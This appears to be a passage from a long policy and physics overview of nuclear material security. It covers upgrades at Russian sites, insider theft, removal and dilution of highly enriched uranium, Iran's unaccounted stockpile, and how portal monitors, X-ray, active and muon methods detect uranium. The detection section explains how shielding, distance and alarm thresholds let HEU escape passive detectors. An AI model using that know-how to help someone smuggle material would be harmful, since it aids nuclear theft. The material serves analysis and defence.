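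There was a case for starting with small sites. If Bunn is right that a site becomes dangerous once it holds enough material for a bomb, the first few dozen kilograms at a site matter more than the next hundred tons. But the big Russian sites also had many more buildings and employees, so more could go wrong there.

The 92% in the last row is the share of the 229 buildings on the agreed plan that the Energy Department counted as secured, not the share of all buildings with weapons-usable material that were secure. In 2007 GAO reported that the plan left out two sites with many buildings and vast amounts of material, because Russia had refused the department access to them. It also found that the department had been counting a building as "secured" after only limited upgrades, even when it planned to do more there. Upgrading the warhead stores was a separate effort, and by then the two American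 departments reported improvements at 62 of them and planned to help at 35 more.

Outside Russia the task was smaller and went faster. By 2008 the United States had completed upgrades at nearly all the facilities with weapons-usable material in the other former Soviet states, although work in Belarus was delayed for several years. Some sites also reduced the amount of material they had to guard. At two sites, including Luch, where the 1992 theft took place, the programme converted more than 9.2 tonnes of HEU into uranium not enriched enough for a bomb, according to World Nuclear News' *Security of Russian nuclear facilities enhanced*.

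### What held the work back

In 2003 GAO blamed the slow progress on Russia's refusal to give access to many sites, and saw little reason to expect a change. The United States wanted to check that it was getting what it had paid for, while Russia was reluctant to show some of its most secret facilities to a former enemy. Bunn thought both had a point. He considered some of the Russian secrecy excessive, because terrorists with a bomb were a far greater danger to Russia than Americans learning a few more secrets. But he also thought the United States would not have let Russian experts into its own equivalent sites.

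These disputes could hold up cheap, useful work for years. The United States delivered dozens of sets of equipment for quick security repairs at warhead stores, but more than four years later they were still in warehouses. The governments could not agree on who would pay about $50 million to install them, or how much access the Americans would get if they paid. The two sides had earlier tried to avoid the problem by letting Russian experts decide what they needed and install it themselves. This got around the secrecy but left the United States less sure how Russia used the equipment.

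The quality of the guards was another weakness, and equipment could not fix it. Around 2004, staff at some sites were propping open security doors for convenience, and guards were patrolling with unloaded guns to avoid accidents. *Securing the Bomb 2008* (Bunn, 2008) still described guards who were poorly trained and sometimes suicidal, many of them badly paid conscripts. An open door no longer delays an intruder, and a guard without ammunition may be unable to stop one even if he arrives in time. The two governments set up a pilot programme on security culture, meaning the habits and attitudes of staff, at ten Russian facilities. However, habits take longer to change than locks, and people outside a site cannot easily measure them.

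Insiders were probably the most serious threat. Corruption was widespread in Russia, and in 1997 Bunn and Holdren warned that economic hardship might produce conspiracies larger and more determined than a standard security system could handle. Systems that could stop one employee or a small gang were a sensible response to the thefts of the early 1990s but offered less protection against a group that included guards and managers. In 2010 Bunn still considered insider theft a substantial threat in Russia, and accounting remained weak at some sites.

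Senior staff can be the hardest insiders to stop, because they can overrule the people who are supposed to watch them. In the mid-1960s, hundreds of kilograms of HEU seemed to be missing from the accounts of NUMEC, a company in Pennsylvania. Bunn thought the evidence on balance pointed to a theft by senior managers on behalf of Israel, but he doubted anyone would ever know for sure.

A more recent case in Belgium shows how hard it can be to identify an insider even when the damage is obvious. In 2014, somebody sabotaged the Doel nuclear power plant, shutting down a reactor at a cost of roughly €30 million. According to NTI, after seven years investigators were sure that an insider had done it but did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

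The last difficulty was maintaining the equipment. Sensors break, and managers who received them for free may not have the money or desire to replace them. American law required Russia to take over sole responsibility for maintaining the systems by January 2013. GAO judged this unlikely to happen in time because some sites still needed upgrades to protect against both insiders and outsiders. Russia was by then much richer than in the 1990s, but Bunn thought it was still spending too little and many sites relied heavily on American money.

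### Did theft fall?

The upgrades improved security at the sites. Bunn, who often criticised the programme for being slow, wrote in 2008 that the difference between security at many Russian sites then and in 1994 was "like night and day".

The only direct evidence of whether theft declined comes from discovered thefts. The IAEA's list of confirmed incidents from 1993 to 2007 has 18 entries, and Bunn classed 15 of them as deliberate theft or smuggling. Ten of these date from 1993 to 1995 and involved a total of about 7.9 kilograms of HEU and plutonium. The other five, spread over the next twelve years, involved only about 0.26 kilograms, most of it from a single arrest in Georgia.

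The recorded rate fell from more than three cases a year to fewer than one every two years, and it seems likely that theft really did decline. Thieves may have got better at avoiding the police, but that would explain the whole drop only if the share of thefts that came to light had fallen to about an eighth of its earlier level while governments were putting more effort into catching smugglers. Some of the early cases may also have existed only because undercover officers were offering to buy, but a decline in theft seems likely even allowing for that.

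The timing, however, makes it hard to give the upgrades most of the credit. The list has no cases between June 1995 and May 1999. Midway through that gap, Bunn and Holdren still considered the vast majority of the material in the former Soviet Union dangerously insecure, and by February 2000 only about a third of the buildings had new systems. Better pay doesn't explain the early fall either, because Russia was still struggling to pay its nuclear workers regularly in 1997. The early fall may have come because would-be thieves learned from the arrests of 1994 and 1995 that buyers were scarce and that many were police officers. The upgrades and the recovery of the Russian economy may then have helped to keep theft rare.

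The later record is thinner, because the IAEA stopped publishing updates to the list after 2008. Georgia seized about 18 grams of HEU in 2010. In 2011 Moldova arrested six people who reportedly had 4.4 grams and claimed they could supply nine kilograms for $31 million. Bunn called this potentially the most serious case in years, since it appeared to involve a real buyer, who was still at large. Sellers often exaggerate, but if this group was telling the truth, kilograms of HEU had left a site without anyone reporting them missing. The theft might also have happened long before the arrests, since a thief could have hidden the material in the early 1990s and waited.

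Better evidence would have to come from tests. Bunn wanted governments to stage realistic attempts at theft by outsiders and insiders, and to judge progress by how many sites could defeat them, since counting installed fences does little to show whether they work. He also supported what he called the "Armageddon test", an idea he credited to Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former American intelligence officer. A small intelligence team would try to buy enough nuclear material for a bomb. A successful purchase would expose a weak site or a smuggling ring, and if the team failed, terrorists probably would too. The team would have to be careful, because a convincing buyer with a lot of money might encourage people to steal material.

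There is therefore good evidence that the upgrades made theft harder, but weaker evidence that they made it rarer. Nothing in the record confirms that they halved a thief's chance of success, as Bunn's model assumed. But a single successful theft could do so much damage that the programme would have been worth its budget even if it had reduced that chance by much less.

### Russia after 2014

Relations between Russia and the United States collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine and annexed Crimea in early 2014. According to the Stanley Foundation, an American policy group, Russia told the United States that it would not extend most of the joint security projects beyond 31 December 2014, and it withdrew from preparations for the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. The planned work was still incomplete. HSToday reported that Russian sites had generally become better at maintaining their systems, but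 that the American programme's records still showed concerns.

When cooperation ended, the United States lost its means of both improving the sites and seeing inside them, and outsiders have known little about them since. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) found hardly any specific information about the sites' condition or about whether Russia had maintained the improvements the United States had paid for. In *Russian Nuclear Material Safety* (2020), a podcast about the report, GAO's David Trimble mentioned a concern that Russia might not be paying enough attention to the threat from insiders.

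The information that is still public mostly concerns Russia's rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2023) gave Russia scores out of 100 of 90 for control and accounting, 88 for response to an attack, 64 for preventing insider threats, 60 for physical protection at sites, and 50 each for cybersecurity and security culture. None of these scores had changed since 2020, but that is weak evidence that security at the sites had held steady, because the index relies largely on laws and published requirements. If the cameras at a site stopped working while the rules stayed in place, the score would stay the same.

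Russia's overall score fell in the 2026 index. NTI attributed this mainly to the suspension of international cooperation and the production of more weapons-usable material. Russia has more material to protect as a result, and other countries are less likely to learn of a problem, though neither change shows that guards have become worse.

### The United States and everyone else

The United States has also suspended international cooperation, according to NTI, although its record fall in the index resulted more from the weakening of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence. The commission oversees civilian and commercial sites. Most American weapons material is held at Energy Department facilities, where the department largely sets and enforces the rules itself, so the changes at the commission may have little immediate effect on that material.

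Independence still matters at the sites the commission does oversee, because operators there have a long history of resisting new security requirements. American officials used to make this argument to Russia. In the 1990s the commission and the Energy Department helped strengthen Russia's nuclear regulator, GAN, so that it could stand up to the ministries it was supposed to control. But in 1995 President Yeltsin took away GAN's authority over the Ministry of Defence, and the atomic energy ministry was also unenthusiastic about independent regulation.

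Weak rules on insiders are common elsewhere. NTI found that of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require employees to report suspicious behaviour. Thirty-three require a site's guards to hold joint exercises with outside forces such as the police and army, but only 21 require them every year, and no country has introduced such a requirement since 2023. Only 12 require annual cybersecurity assessments, although the cameras, alarms and material accounts at a modern site all run on computers.

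Countries also have fewer ways to share information. The United States and Russia founded a joint initiative against nuclear terrorism in 2006, and it grew to 89 member countries before it paused after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Romania set up a replacement, which has 63 members. Russia, China and India, which all hold nuclear weapons, did not join it.

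## Removing material so that nothing is left to steal

A fence that the United States paid for in 2005 protects Russian plutonium today only if someone has maintained it, and outsiders now have few ways to check. Removing the material avoids this problem, because an empty vault needs no guards or spare parts and holds nothing to steal, even if the staff turn dishonest or the host government turns hostile.

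Ukraine shipped out the last of its HEU in March 2012, including the stock at an institute in Sevastopol. Two years later Russia annexed Crimea, and in 2022 Russian shells hit the institute in Kharkiv that had also held HEU. By then neither institute had any left. By contrast, a physics institute in Sukhumi, Georgia, still held between 0.7 and 2 kilograms of HEU when its staff fled during the war in Abkhazia in the early 1990s. When Russian specialists got in a few years later, the HEU was gone, and nobody has publicly accounted for it.

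### Why the last kilograms matter most

If risk barely grows with the size of a stock, as in Bunn's model, removing 99% of the material from a very large site achieves almost nothing, because a thief could still find enough there. Emptying a small site removes its whole contribution to the risk, and moving its material to a large store adds very little, since the store already has more than any thief could use.

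Suppose a country has one site with 100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and nine with 50 kilograms each, and thieves are equally likely to succeed at any of them. Clearing the nine small sites removes 450 kilograms, less than half a percent of the total, and leaves one target instead of ten. Halving the stock at the big site removes 50 tonnes but leaves all ten targets. After the small sites are cleared, the thieves might turn to the last one, so the benefit depends on how much better its guards are. But the government can then spend its whole security budget there.

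Tonnage still matters, partly because measurement errors at a bigger plant can hide a bigger theft. A large stock also lets a government build more weapons. That concern is separate from theft, and it is the reason for some of the largest disposal programmes.

### Shipping, conversion and dilution

The simplest method is to ship the material to a better-guarded site. Most research reactors outside the nuclear-armed states got their fuel from the United States or the Soviet Union, so the two suppliers arranged to take it back. Transport exposes the material to violent theft for a few hours or days, but leaving it in place may expose it for decades.

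The material has to go somewhere safer than where it came from, and even the best sites have security failures. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium.

Shipping fuel away doesn't help for long if the reactor needs more of it. Engineers therefore convert reactors to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the core, fuel enriched to 19.75% must contain about 4.6 times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 90%, and slightly more in practice because the extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Designers can't enlarge the core to fit the extra uranium, so they have to pack it more densely into each fuel element.

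An American programme has worked on such fuels since 1978, and more than 100 reactors and isotope plants have converted or closed. Several of the most powerful research reactors, including some in the United States, still use HEU because no suitable fuel is ready for them. Operators have often resisted conversion because it costs money and can reduce performance. Bunn argued that governments should also pay little-used reactors to shut down, which might be cheaper than converting them.

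Dilution, or downblending, makes HEU useless for a bomb by mixing it with uranium that contains much less uranium-235. The amount of blending material needed for each kilogram of HEU follows from the three enrichment levels:

*blending material per kilogram = (HEU level − product level) ÷ (product level − blending level)*

To turn 90% HEU into 4.5% reactor fuel, a plant mixes each kilogram of HEU with 28.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.5%. A thief would then have to steal about thirty times as much uranium and enrich it again, which no terrorist group can do, though a government with centrifuges could.

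Plutonium cannot be made unusable as easily, because almost any mixture of its isotopes can be used in a weapon. Governments can burn it in reactors, or mix it with other substances and bury it, but both methods are slow and expensive.

### Sapphire, Vinca and the purchase of 500 tonnes

In 1993 officials in newly independent Kazakhstan told an American diplomat that the Ulba metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk held roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It was left over from a Soviet submarine fuel programme and was stored in a padlocked warehouse. Kazakhstan had no use for it, and Russia did not object to the Americans taking it.

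Even with everyone willing, Project Sapphire took more than a year to arrange. An American specialist had to visit and confirm what the material was, and agencies in Washington argued over who would pay. In October 1994 a team of 31 Americans flew in and worked twelve-hour shifts for about a month to repack the uranium into 448 shipping containers. After delays for winter weather, three military transport planes carried 581 kilograms to the United States, and trucks took it on to Y-12. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in money and aid, and still had HEU at other sites after the operation.

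The Vinca institute near Belgrade had 48 kilograms of fresh reactor fuel enriched to 80%. In August 2002 about 1,200 soldiers and police guarded the road while a convoy took it to the airport, and a plane flew it to Russia. The main obstacle had been money to deal with the institute's pool of corroding spent fuel, because the Yugoslav authorities wanted help with that before they would give up the fresh fuel. American law did not let the government spend its nonproliferation money on a clean-up, so NTI, then a new charity, promised $5 million. The spent fuel, which contained another 13 kilograms of HEU, did not leave until 2010, and by then the clean-up had cost more than $50 million.

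The largest programme by far was commercial. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 1991 that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads as reactor fuel. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU over twenty years and shipped about 14,400 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to the United States, where it supplied about half the country's nuclear fuel. Russia earned about $17 billion, mostly from American power companies that bought the fuel.

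Relying on the market caused difficulties. Reactor fuel gets its value partly from the natural uranium in it and partly from the work of enriching it. The American company that handled the purchases paid Russia only for the enrichment. Russia was due natural uranium in return for the rest, but trade restrictions made that uranium hard to sell. Russia suspended deliveries for a time in the late 1990s. To rescue the deal, the US government bought $325 million worth of the uranium, and Western companies agreed to buy more.

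The table compares the three programmes. The IAEA's significant quantity for HEU is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

| Programme | HEU | Significant quantities | Approximate cost | Sites cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapphire, 1994 | 581 kg at about 90% | 21 | $25 million | One warehouse |
| Vinca, 2002 | 48 kg at 80% | 1.5 | Under $10 million for the fresh fuel | One, apart from spent fuel |
| HEU purchase, 1993–2013 | 500 tonnes at about 90% | 18,000 | $17 billion, mostly from fuel sales | Not its aim |

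In Bunn's model, each theft causes an expected loss of $1.12 trillion, so removing the fresh fuel from Vinca was worth the money if it had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a theft.

The purchase is harder to judge as a defence against theft. It eliminated about ten thousand times as much material as the Vinca flight, but the big Russian sites kept plenty more, and the HEU had to be processed in bulk and carried between plants by train. On the other hand, it brought money to the Russian nuclear industry when unpaid workers had a strong motive to steal. Its clearest achievement was disarmament, since the uranium from thousands of warheads can't easily go back into weapons.

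### Countries cleared, and stocks growing again

When the last HEU left a research reactor in Nigeria in December 2018, the NNSA counted 33 countries and Taiwan as free of HEU. American-led efforts of this kind have removed or disposed of about seven tonnes of HEU and plutonium, not counting the Russian purchase. That is less than 0.5% of the present world stock, but by Bunn's reasoning it is probably a much larger share of the risk.

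The countries that gave up their material mostly had little reason to keep it, so the remaining cases are harder. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its HEU but suspended the plan in 2011 in response to American sanctions. South Africa still has about 200 kilograms of HEU from its dismantled weapons programme and has refused American requests to give it up. In November 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, where South Africa keeps the material, and shot an employee. They did not reach the HEU, and the police never established what the attackers wanted.

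A country can withdraw its consent even on the day of a removal. In November 2009 Libya refused to let a Russian plane collect 5.2 kilograms of HEU in spent fuel, apparently because its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, felt slighted by the United States. The loaded casks stood under light guard for a month before Libya relented. Civil war broke out there little more than a year later, in early 2011.

The large disposal programmes have stalled. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium, but Russia suspended its part in 2016, and IPFM reported that it formally withdrew in October 2025. The United States ended its programme to dilute and bury plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry instead, though it still dilutes some of its surplus HEU. France has said it will use material from weapons it dismantled in the 1990s to make new ones if it needs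 to.

New production adds to these stocks, most of all in the countries that NTI singled out for reprocessing spent fuel. India also makes HEU for naval reactors, and Pakistan makes both HEU and plutonium for weapons. Adding a tonne to a store that already holds fifty does little to increase the risk of theft, but reprocessing plants handle plutonium in bulk, which makes losses harder to spot, and naval fuel passes through factories and shipyards. If American companies accept the offer of surplus plutonium, it will also travel to more places than if the government had buried it.

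### Iran's uranium after June 2025

Iran's HEU is the hardest current case for a policy of removal. When Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% and another 184.1 kilograms enriched to 20%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The 60% material alone is about ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms (98%) of the 60% material, and the rest was estimated from the plants' operating records.

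IAEA inspections are mainly meant to find out whether a government is diverting material to weapons. Inspectors do not guard the material, but their counts also give outsiders their best assurance that none has gone missing. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of HEU within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

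On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing began that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors then regained some access. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, and inspectors visited several sites that the bombing had not damaged. On 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility with nuclear material, but Iran had not let them into any of the bombed facilities, where the enriched uranium had been.

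The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped altogether. They resumed in early June at a single site, the Bushehr power plant. In September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China, which can veto its decisions, had opposed the vote. Iran said it would accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

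### What is known about where it is

The most reliable information about the uranium's location predates the bombing. Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA later saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in satellite images, and in February 2026 it asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied only that they had been attacked. The IAEA can't tell from images of the entrance whether the vehicles were taking uranium out, bringing something in, or there for repairs.

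Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. That is an informed judgement, but it is still an inference, because no inspector has seen the material since the war of June 2025. As the first strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials and promised to explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Those measures may have included moving some of the uranium.

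Reports from American intelligence are more detailed but harder to check. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN story based on five people familiar with the intelligence, who described uranium buried in tunnels at several sites, mainly Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow. Iran had reportedly spent recent weeks collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances, after American forces prepared a ground mission to seize the uranium and President Trump blocked it. If the story is right, Iran probably believes it has something valuable inside, or wants others to believe so.

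The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* placed it inside the Isfahan tunnels, and diplomats told Reuters they think so too (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that Reuters saw, the agency called its lack of information about Iran's HEU a matter of serious proliferation concern. By then it had not counted the HEU for seventeen months, though it aims to do so every month.

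### The talks about removal

Removing enriched uranium from a country that can make more works only as long as limits on its enrichment hold. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia but kept centrifuges. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran built up a new and more dangerous stock. Kazakhstan and Serbia had no enrichment plants, so they could not replace the material removed from them.

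In June 2026 American and Iranian negotiators drew up a memorandum that required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In return the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later complained that fighting had resumed 15 days after that month's ceasefire agreement. In late October ANI (2026) reported a draft framework whose options included sending the HEU to an agreed third country. Within two weeks the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave Iran, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

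By 21 November the talks had stalled. webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the United States demanded written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the uranium enriched to 60% but ruled out sending it abroad, and he wanted assurances against another war.

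One possible compromise is to dilute the uranium inside Iran. Bringing 440.9 kilograms from 60% down to 5% would take only about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium, but Iran would first have to dig the material out. According to Crissy, that would require heavy machinery and extensive mine clearance even if Iran did the work itself. Inspectors would then have to confirm how much went into the mixture. Dilution would permanently prevent thieves from using the uranium in a weapon, but the Iranian government could re-enrich it if it had working centrifuges, which is one reason the missing enrichment plant matters so much.

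Counting the material will be difficult even if Iran agrees to its removal. Some cylinders may have been damaged, and Iran could keep part of the stock by claiming it was destroyed or can't be reached. The IAEA would compare what came out of the tunnels with a figure from June 2025. If the total fell 50 kilograms short, inspectors might not be able to tell whether the missing uranium was under the rubble or in another building.

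### When the holder refuses

Bunn's case for working at the source depends heavily on knowing where the material is. Iran's government presumably knows, but the governments that want the material removed do not. They used to learn this from inspectors, who could work only with Iran's permission and in reasonable safety. The war made inspections unsafe, and Iran then withheld permission.

Force has been a poor substitute so far. The bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which made it much harder for Iran to produce more HEU. But it did not remove the existing HEU, and it ended the inspections that had kept track of it. To remove that stock, somebody would have to go in and collect a few hundred kilograms of uranium from a tunnel. The threat of a raid seems to have led Iran to bury it more deeply.

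This matters more for the danger of an Iranian bomb than for the danger of theft. A collapsed and mined tunnel is a better barrier against ordinary thieves than most vaults. The risk of theft would rise if the government dug the uranium out during a crisis or lost control of the soldiers guarding it. It would already be higher if some of the stock had gone somewhere less secure before the bombing began.

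Removal is therefore most reliable where the holder has no use for the material and cannot make more, and much less reliable where a government sees its stockpile as protection or a bargaining chip. Outsiders can offer more in return, as they did at Vinca with $5 million, but Iran is asking for security guarantees and sanctions relief, which are much harder to supply than money. Until the two sides agree, other governments have to rely on satellites and informants to notice if the uranium moves. If it left the tunnels unseen, it would be hard to find because it gives off very little radiation.

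## Why shielded uranium is hard to detect

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) gives off little radiation, and most of it is easy to block, so detectors that work well for many other radioactive materials may miss HEU.

### What the two materials give off

Atoms give off radiation when they decay, so a material that decays slowly gives off a faint signal. Half of any quantity of uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to decay, compared with about 24,000 years for plutonium-239. The two kinds of radiation that can travel far enough to reach a detector outside a vehicle are neutrons and gamma rays, which resemble X-rays but come from the atom's nucleus.

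Most of the gamma rays from uranium-235 have fairly low energy, and the uranium itself absorbs many of them. In a large sample, the main gamma ray reaches the detector from only part of the material, according to *The Measurement of Uranium Enrichment*, a chapter of a Los Alamos manual on measuring nuclear material. The detector in effect registers only an outer layer. A compact lump with eight times the mass of another has only four times the surface area, so its signal is only about four times as strong. HEU also emits gamma rays that penetrate better, but far fewer of them.

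Plutonium is much easier to detect by its neutrons than highly enriched uranium (HEU). A kilogram of plutonium emits about 60,000 neutrons a second and a kilogram of HEU about 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010). Few ordinary goods emit neutrons, so a neutron alarm is a strong reason to search a vehicle. Plutonium's gamma rays are also harder to block than those of HEU. A detector that performs well in tests with plutonium may therefore still miss HEU.

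### Distance, time and background

Radiation spreads out in all directions, so a detector twice as far away catches a quarter as much. Material in between absorbs some of the rest. For a given detector, the number of extra counts that an object produces follows this relation:

*extra counts ∝ source strength × time × e^(−μx) ÷ r²*

Here *r* is the distance, *x* is the thickness of whatever lies in between, and *μ* describes how strongly that material absorbs the radiation.

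The detector also counts natural radiation from the ground, the air and space. This background varies at random, and if it averages *B* counts, it typically strays from that average by about the square root of *B*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Special Nuclear Material Doorway Monitors* (2015), its guide to exit detectors at American plants, gives the usual rule for an alarm:

*G > B + n√B*

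*G* is the count while someone or something is in the detector, and *n* sets how far *G* must be above the background. The next table uses invented numbers and sets *n* at 4. In the starting case, a vehicle spends four seconds in front of a detector that registers 100 background counts a second, and an object inside the vehicle adds 30 counts a second.

| Case | Background counts | Random variation | Extra counts | Extra counts ÷ variation | Chance of alarm |
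|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 20 | 120 | 6.0 | 96% |
| Half the time | 200 | 14 | 60 | 4.2 | 58% |
| Half the rays blocked | 400 | 20 | 60 | 3.0 | 18% |
| Twice the distance | 400 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | Under 1% |

Halving the time a vehicle spends near the detector reduces the chance of an alarm the least, because the random variation shrinks as well. Doubling the distance between the vehicle and the detector nearly eliminates that chance. To compensate for the greater distance, the vehicle would have to stay sixteen times as long, or 64 seconds instead of four, which would cause long queues at a busy crossing.

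Shielding is worse because its effect multiplies with each layer. If one layer blocks half the rays, two layers block three quarters, and ten let through only about one in a thousand. The detector would then need about a million times as long, or seven weeks in this example. Better electronics or a larger detector can't make up for a loss that large.

Lowering *n* makes the detector more sensitive but causes more false alarms. According to Weber and Enders (2024), in *Operational Guidelines for Use of Radiation Portal Monitors in Nuclear Facilities*, random variation alone sets off an alarm about once in 741 passages if *n* is 3, and once in 31,574 if it is 4. At a crossing with 5,000 vehicles a day, that means about seven false alarms a day if *n* is 3, and about one every six days if it is 4.

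The vehicle's metal blocks some of the background radiation. If a truck blocks a tenth of it, the count in the example starts 40 below the empty-lane average, and radiation from the object must make up that difference before it can raise the count above the average. This lowers the chance of an alarm from 96% to about 50%.

Some harmless cargo, such as ceramics and cat litter, contains enough natural radioactivity to set off nuisance alarms. Measuring for longer doesn't resolve these alarms because the radiation is real, so inspectors have to find out what is emitting it. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a detector that measures those energies precisely can identify the isotope.

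Many radiation portal monitors, the fixed detectors that vehicles drive through, use a plastic that is cheap and comes in large sheets but is poor at distinguishing radiation of different energies. Germanium crystals do this well, but they work only at about −200°C and can cost $100,000 each, and a monitor for large vehicles needs four to eight. Even a perfect identification system needs some radiation to reach it, so it is of little use against a well-shielded object.

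### Looking for the shielding

An X-ray machine responds to density instead of radioactivity. It sends a beam through the cargo and records how much comes out on the other side. Uranium and dense shielding both block much of the beam. Dense shielding that hides uranium from a radiation detector therefore makes the suspicious area in the X-ray image bigger, which can make the uranium easier to find.

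In another invented example, passive detectors, which only register the radiation an object gives off, catch 60% of unshielded loads and 5% of shielded ones, while X-ray inspection catches 20% of unshielded loads and 70% of shielded ones. A smuggler who faces only the passive detector can cut the chance of being caught from 60% to 5% by shielding the uranium. If every load goes through both and they fail independently, the chance of being caught is 68% without shielding and about 72% with it, so shielding no longer helps. For this reason, Congress required foreign ports to use both kinds of equipment on containers bound for the United States.

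Using X-ray systems alongside radiation portal monitors still depends on people reading the images correctly. An operator may overlook a small piece of nuclear material, especially in a cluttered image. According to GAO in January 2026, officers at American land crossings review the images for possible contraband or hidden people and send suspicious vehicles for further inspection. They presumably find mostly drugs and other ordinary contraband, so they get very little practice at recognising uranium. X-ray systems can also interfere with the portal monitors, which was one reason American customs had not deployed some of them, according to *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*, an account by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

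In the late 2000s the US government tried to make the machines recognise heavy elements automatically. One contractor, SAIC, built a test unit that used X-rays of two energies to sort materials by atomic number, the number of protons in each atom. SAIC expected to charge $4 million to $7 million per machine. By April 2010 it had run out of funding and taken the test unit apart.

### Active detection

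An active detector sends in neutrons or high-energy gamma rays or X-rays to split some of the uranium's atoms, rather than waiting for them to decay. Each split releases new neutrons and gamma rays, so the signal depends on the strength of the beam. *High-fidelity photoneutron detection via neutron activation analysis* (2025) recommends adding this method to portal monitors because HEU gives off so little radiation by itself. Shielding still weakens both the incoming beam and the outgoing radiation, but a stronger beam can overcome more of it.

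A strong beam is dangerous to people, including drivers and stowaways. *Testing Requirements for Active Interrogation Systems* (2019) describes the machines as intended only for cargo because of this danger and because they are expensive and complicated. The operator may also need thick walls or a wide safety zone around the machine, but many ports are short of space.

Active methods are well suited to laboratories and nuclear sites, where an object can sit still for a long time. At Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, Ali, Bentoumi and colleagues (2023) designed a system that counts the neutrons a sample emits naturally, then uses a neutron source to trigger more. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026) describes portable equipment for checking warhead components under a future arms treaty. The equipment sends neutrons through the object and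 measures which energies are missing from those that emerge. Each isotope absorbs a different set of energies, so the missing ones show which isotopes are present.

Versions for border use were still at the research stage in 2026. *Improved contraband detection using an experimentally optimized neutron active interrogation pulse structure* (2026) reports university experiments, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, on how best to pulse a neutron beam. Another group used a very powerful laser to produce X-rays and neutrons together. It measured the beams in a laboratory but only simulated using the neutrons on nuclear material (*Simultaneous PW-scale laser driven MeV X-ray and neutron beam characterization*, 2026).

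### Muon imaging

Muon imaging uses muons, particles that form when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere, so it needs no beam and exposes nobody to extra radiation. Muons pass easily through a loaded truck, and heavy atoms deflect them more than light atoms do. A scanner tracks each muon on its way in and out, and software uses the deflections to build a three-dimensional map of the cargo.

Muon scanning is slow because only about one muon a minute crosses each square centimetre. An object ten centimetres across therefore gets roughly a hundred a minute, and each deflection is partly random. Scanners also usually can't measure a muon's momentum, and a low-momentum muon may bend as much in light material as a high-momentum one does in dense material.

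In April 2010 Decision Sciences, an American company, estimated that its muon scanner could clear most containers in under a minute. The government office responsible for nuclear detection replied that data from a January demonstration did not support this. A later simulation, *Muon Imaging for Illicit Cargo Detection* (2025), suggested that 20 to 60 seconds might be enough to detect an anomaly, but a full image would take about half an hour.

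In *From Simulation to Real Scans*, Bueno Rodriguez, Hrytsiuk and colleagues (2026) trained software on simulated harmless cargo to flag anything that did not fit, and tested it on hour-long scans of a real sealed container. The software located handguns inside tanks of liquid. However, every real scan contained guns, so the test could not measure how often the software would raise a false alarm on harmless cargo.

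Their simulations also showed that such software can easily fail when the cargo changes. When they trained it on scenes with one tank and tested it on scenes with two, a simple scoring method did worse than guessing, and their improved method ranked a scene with a gun above a harmless one only about 74% of the time. Uranium should be easier to detect than a handgun because it deflects muons more strongly, but they did not test uranium.

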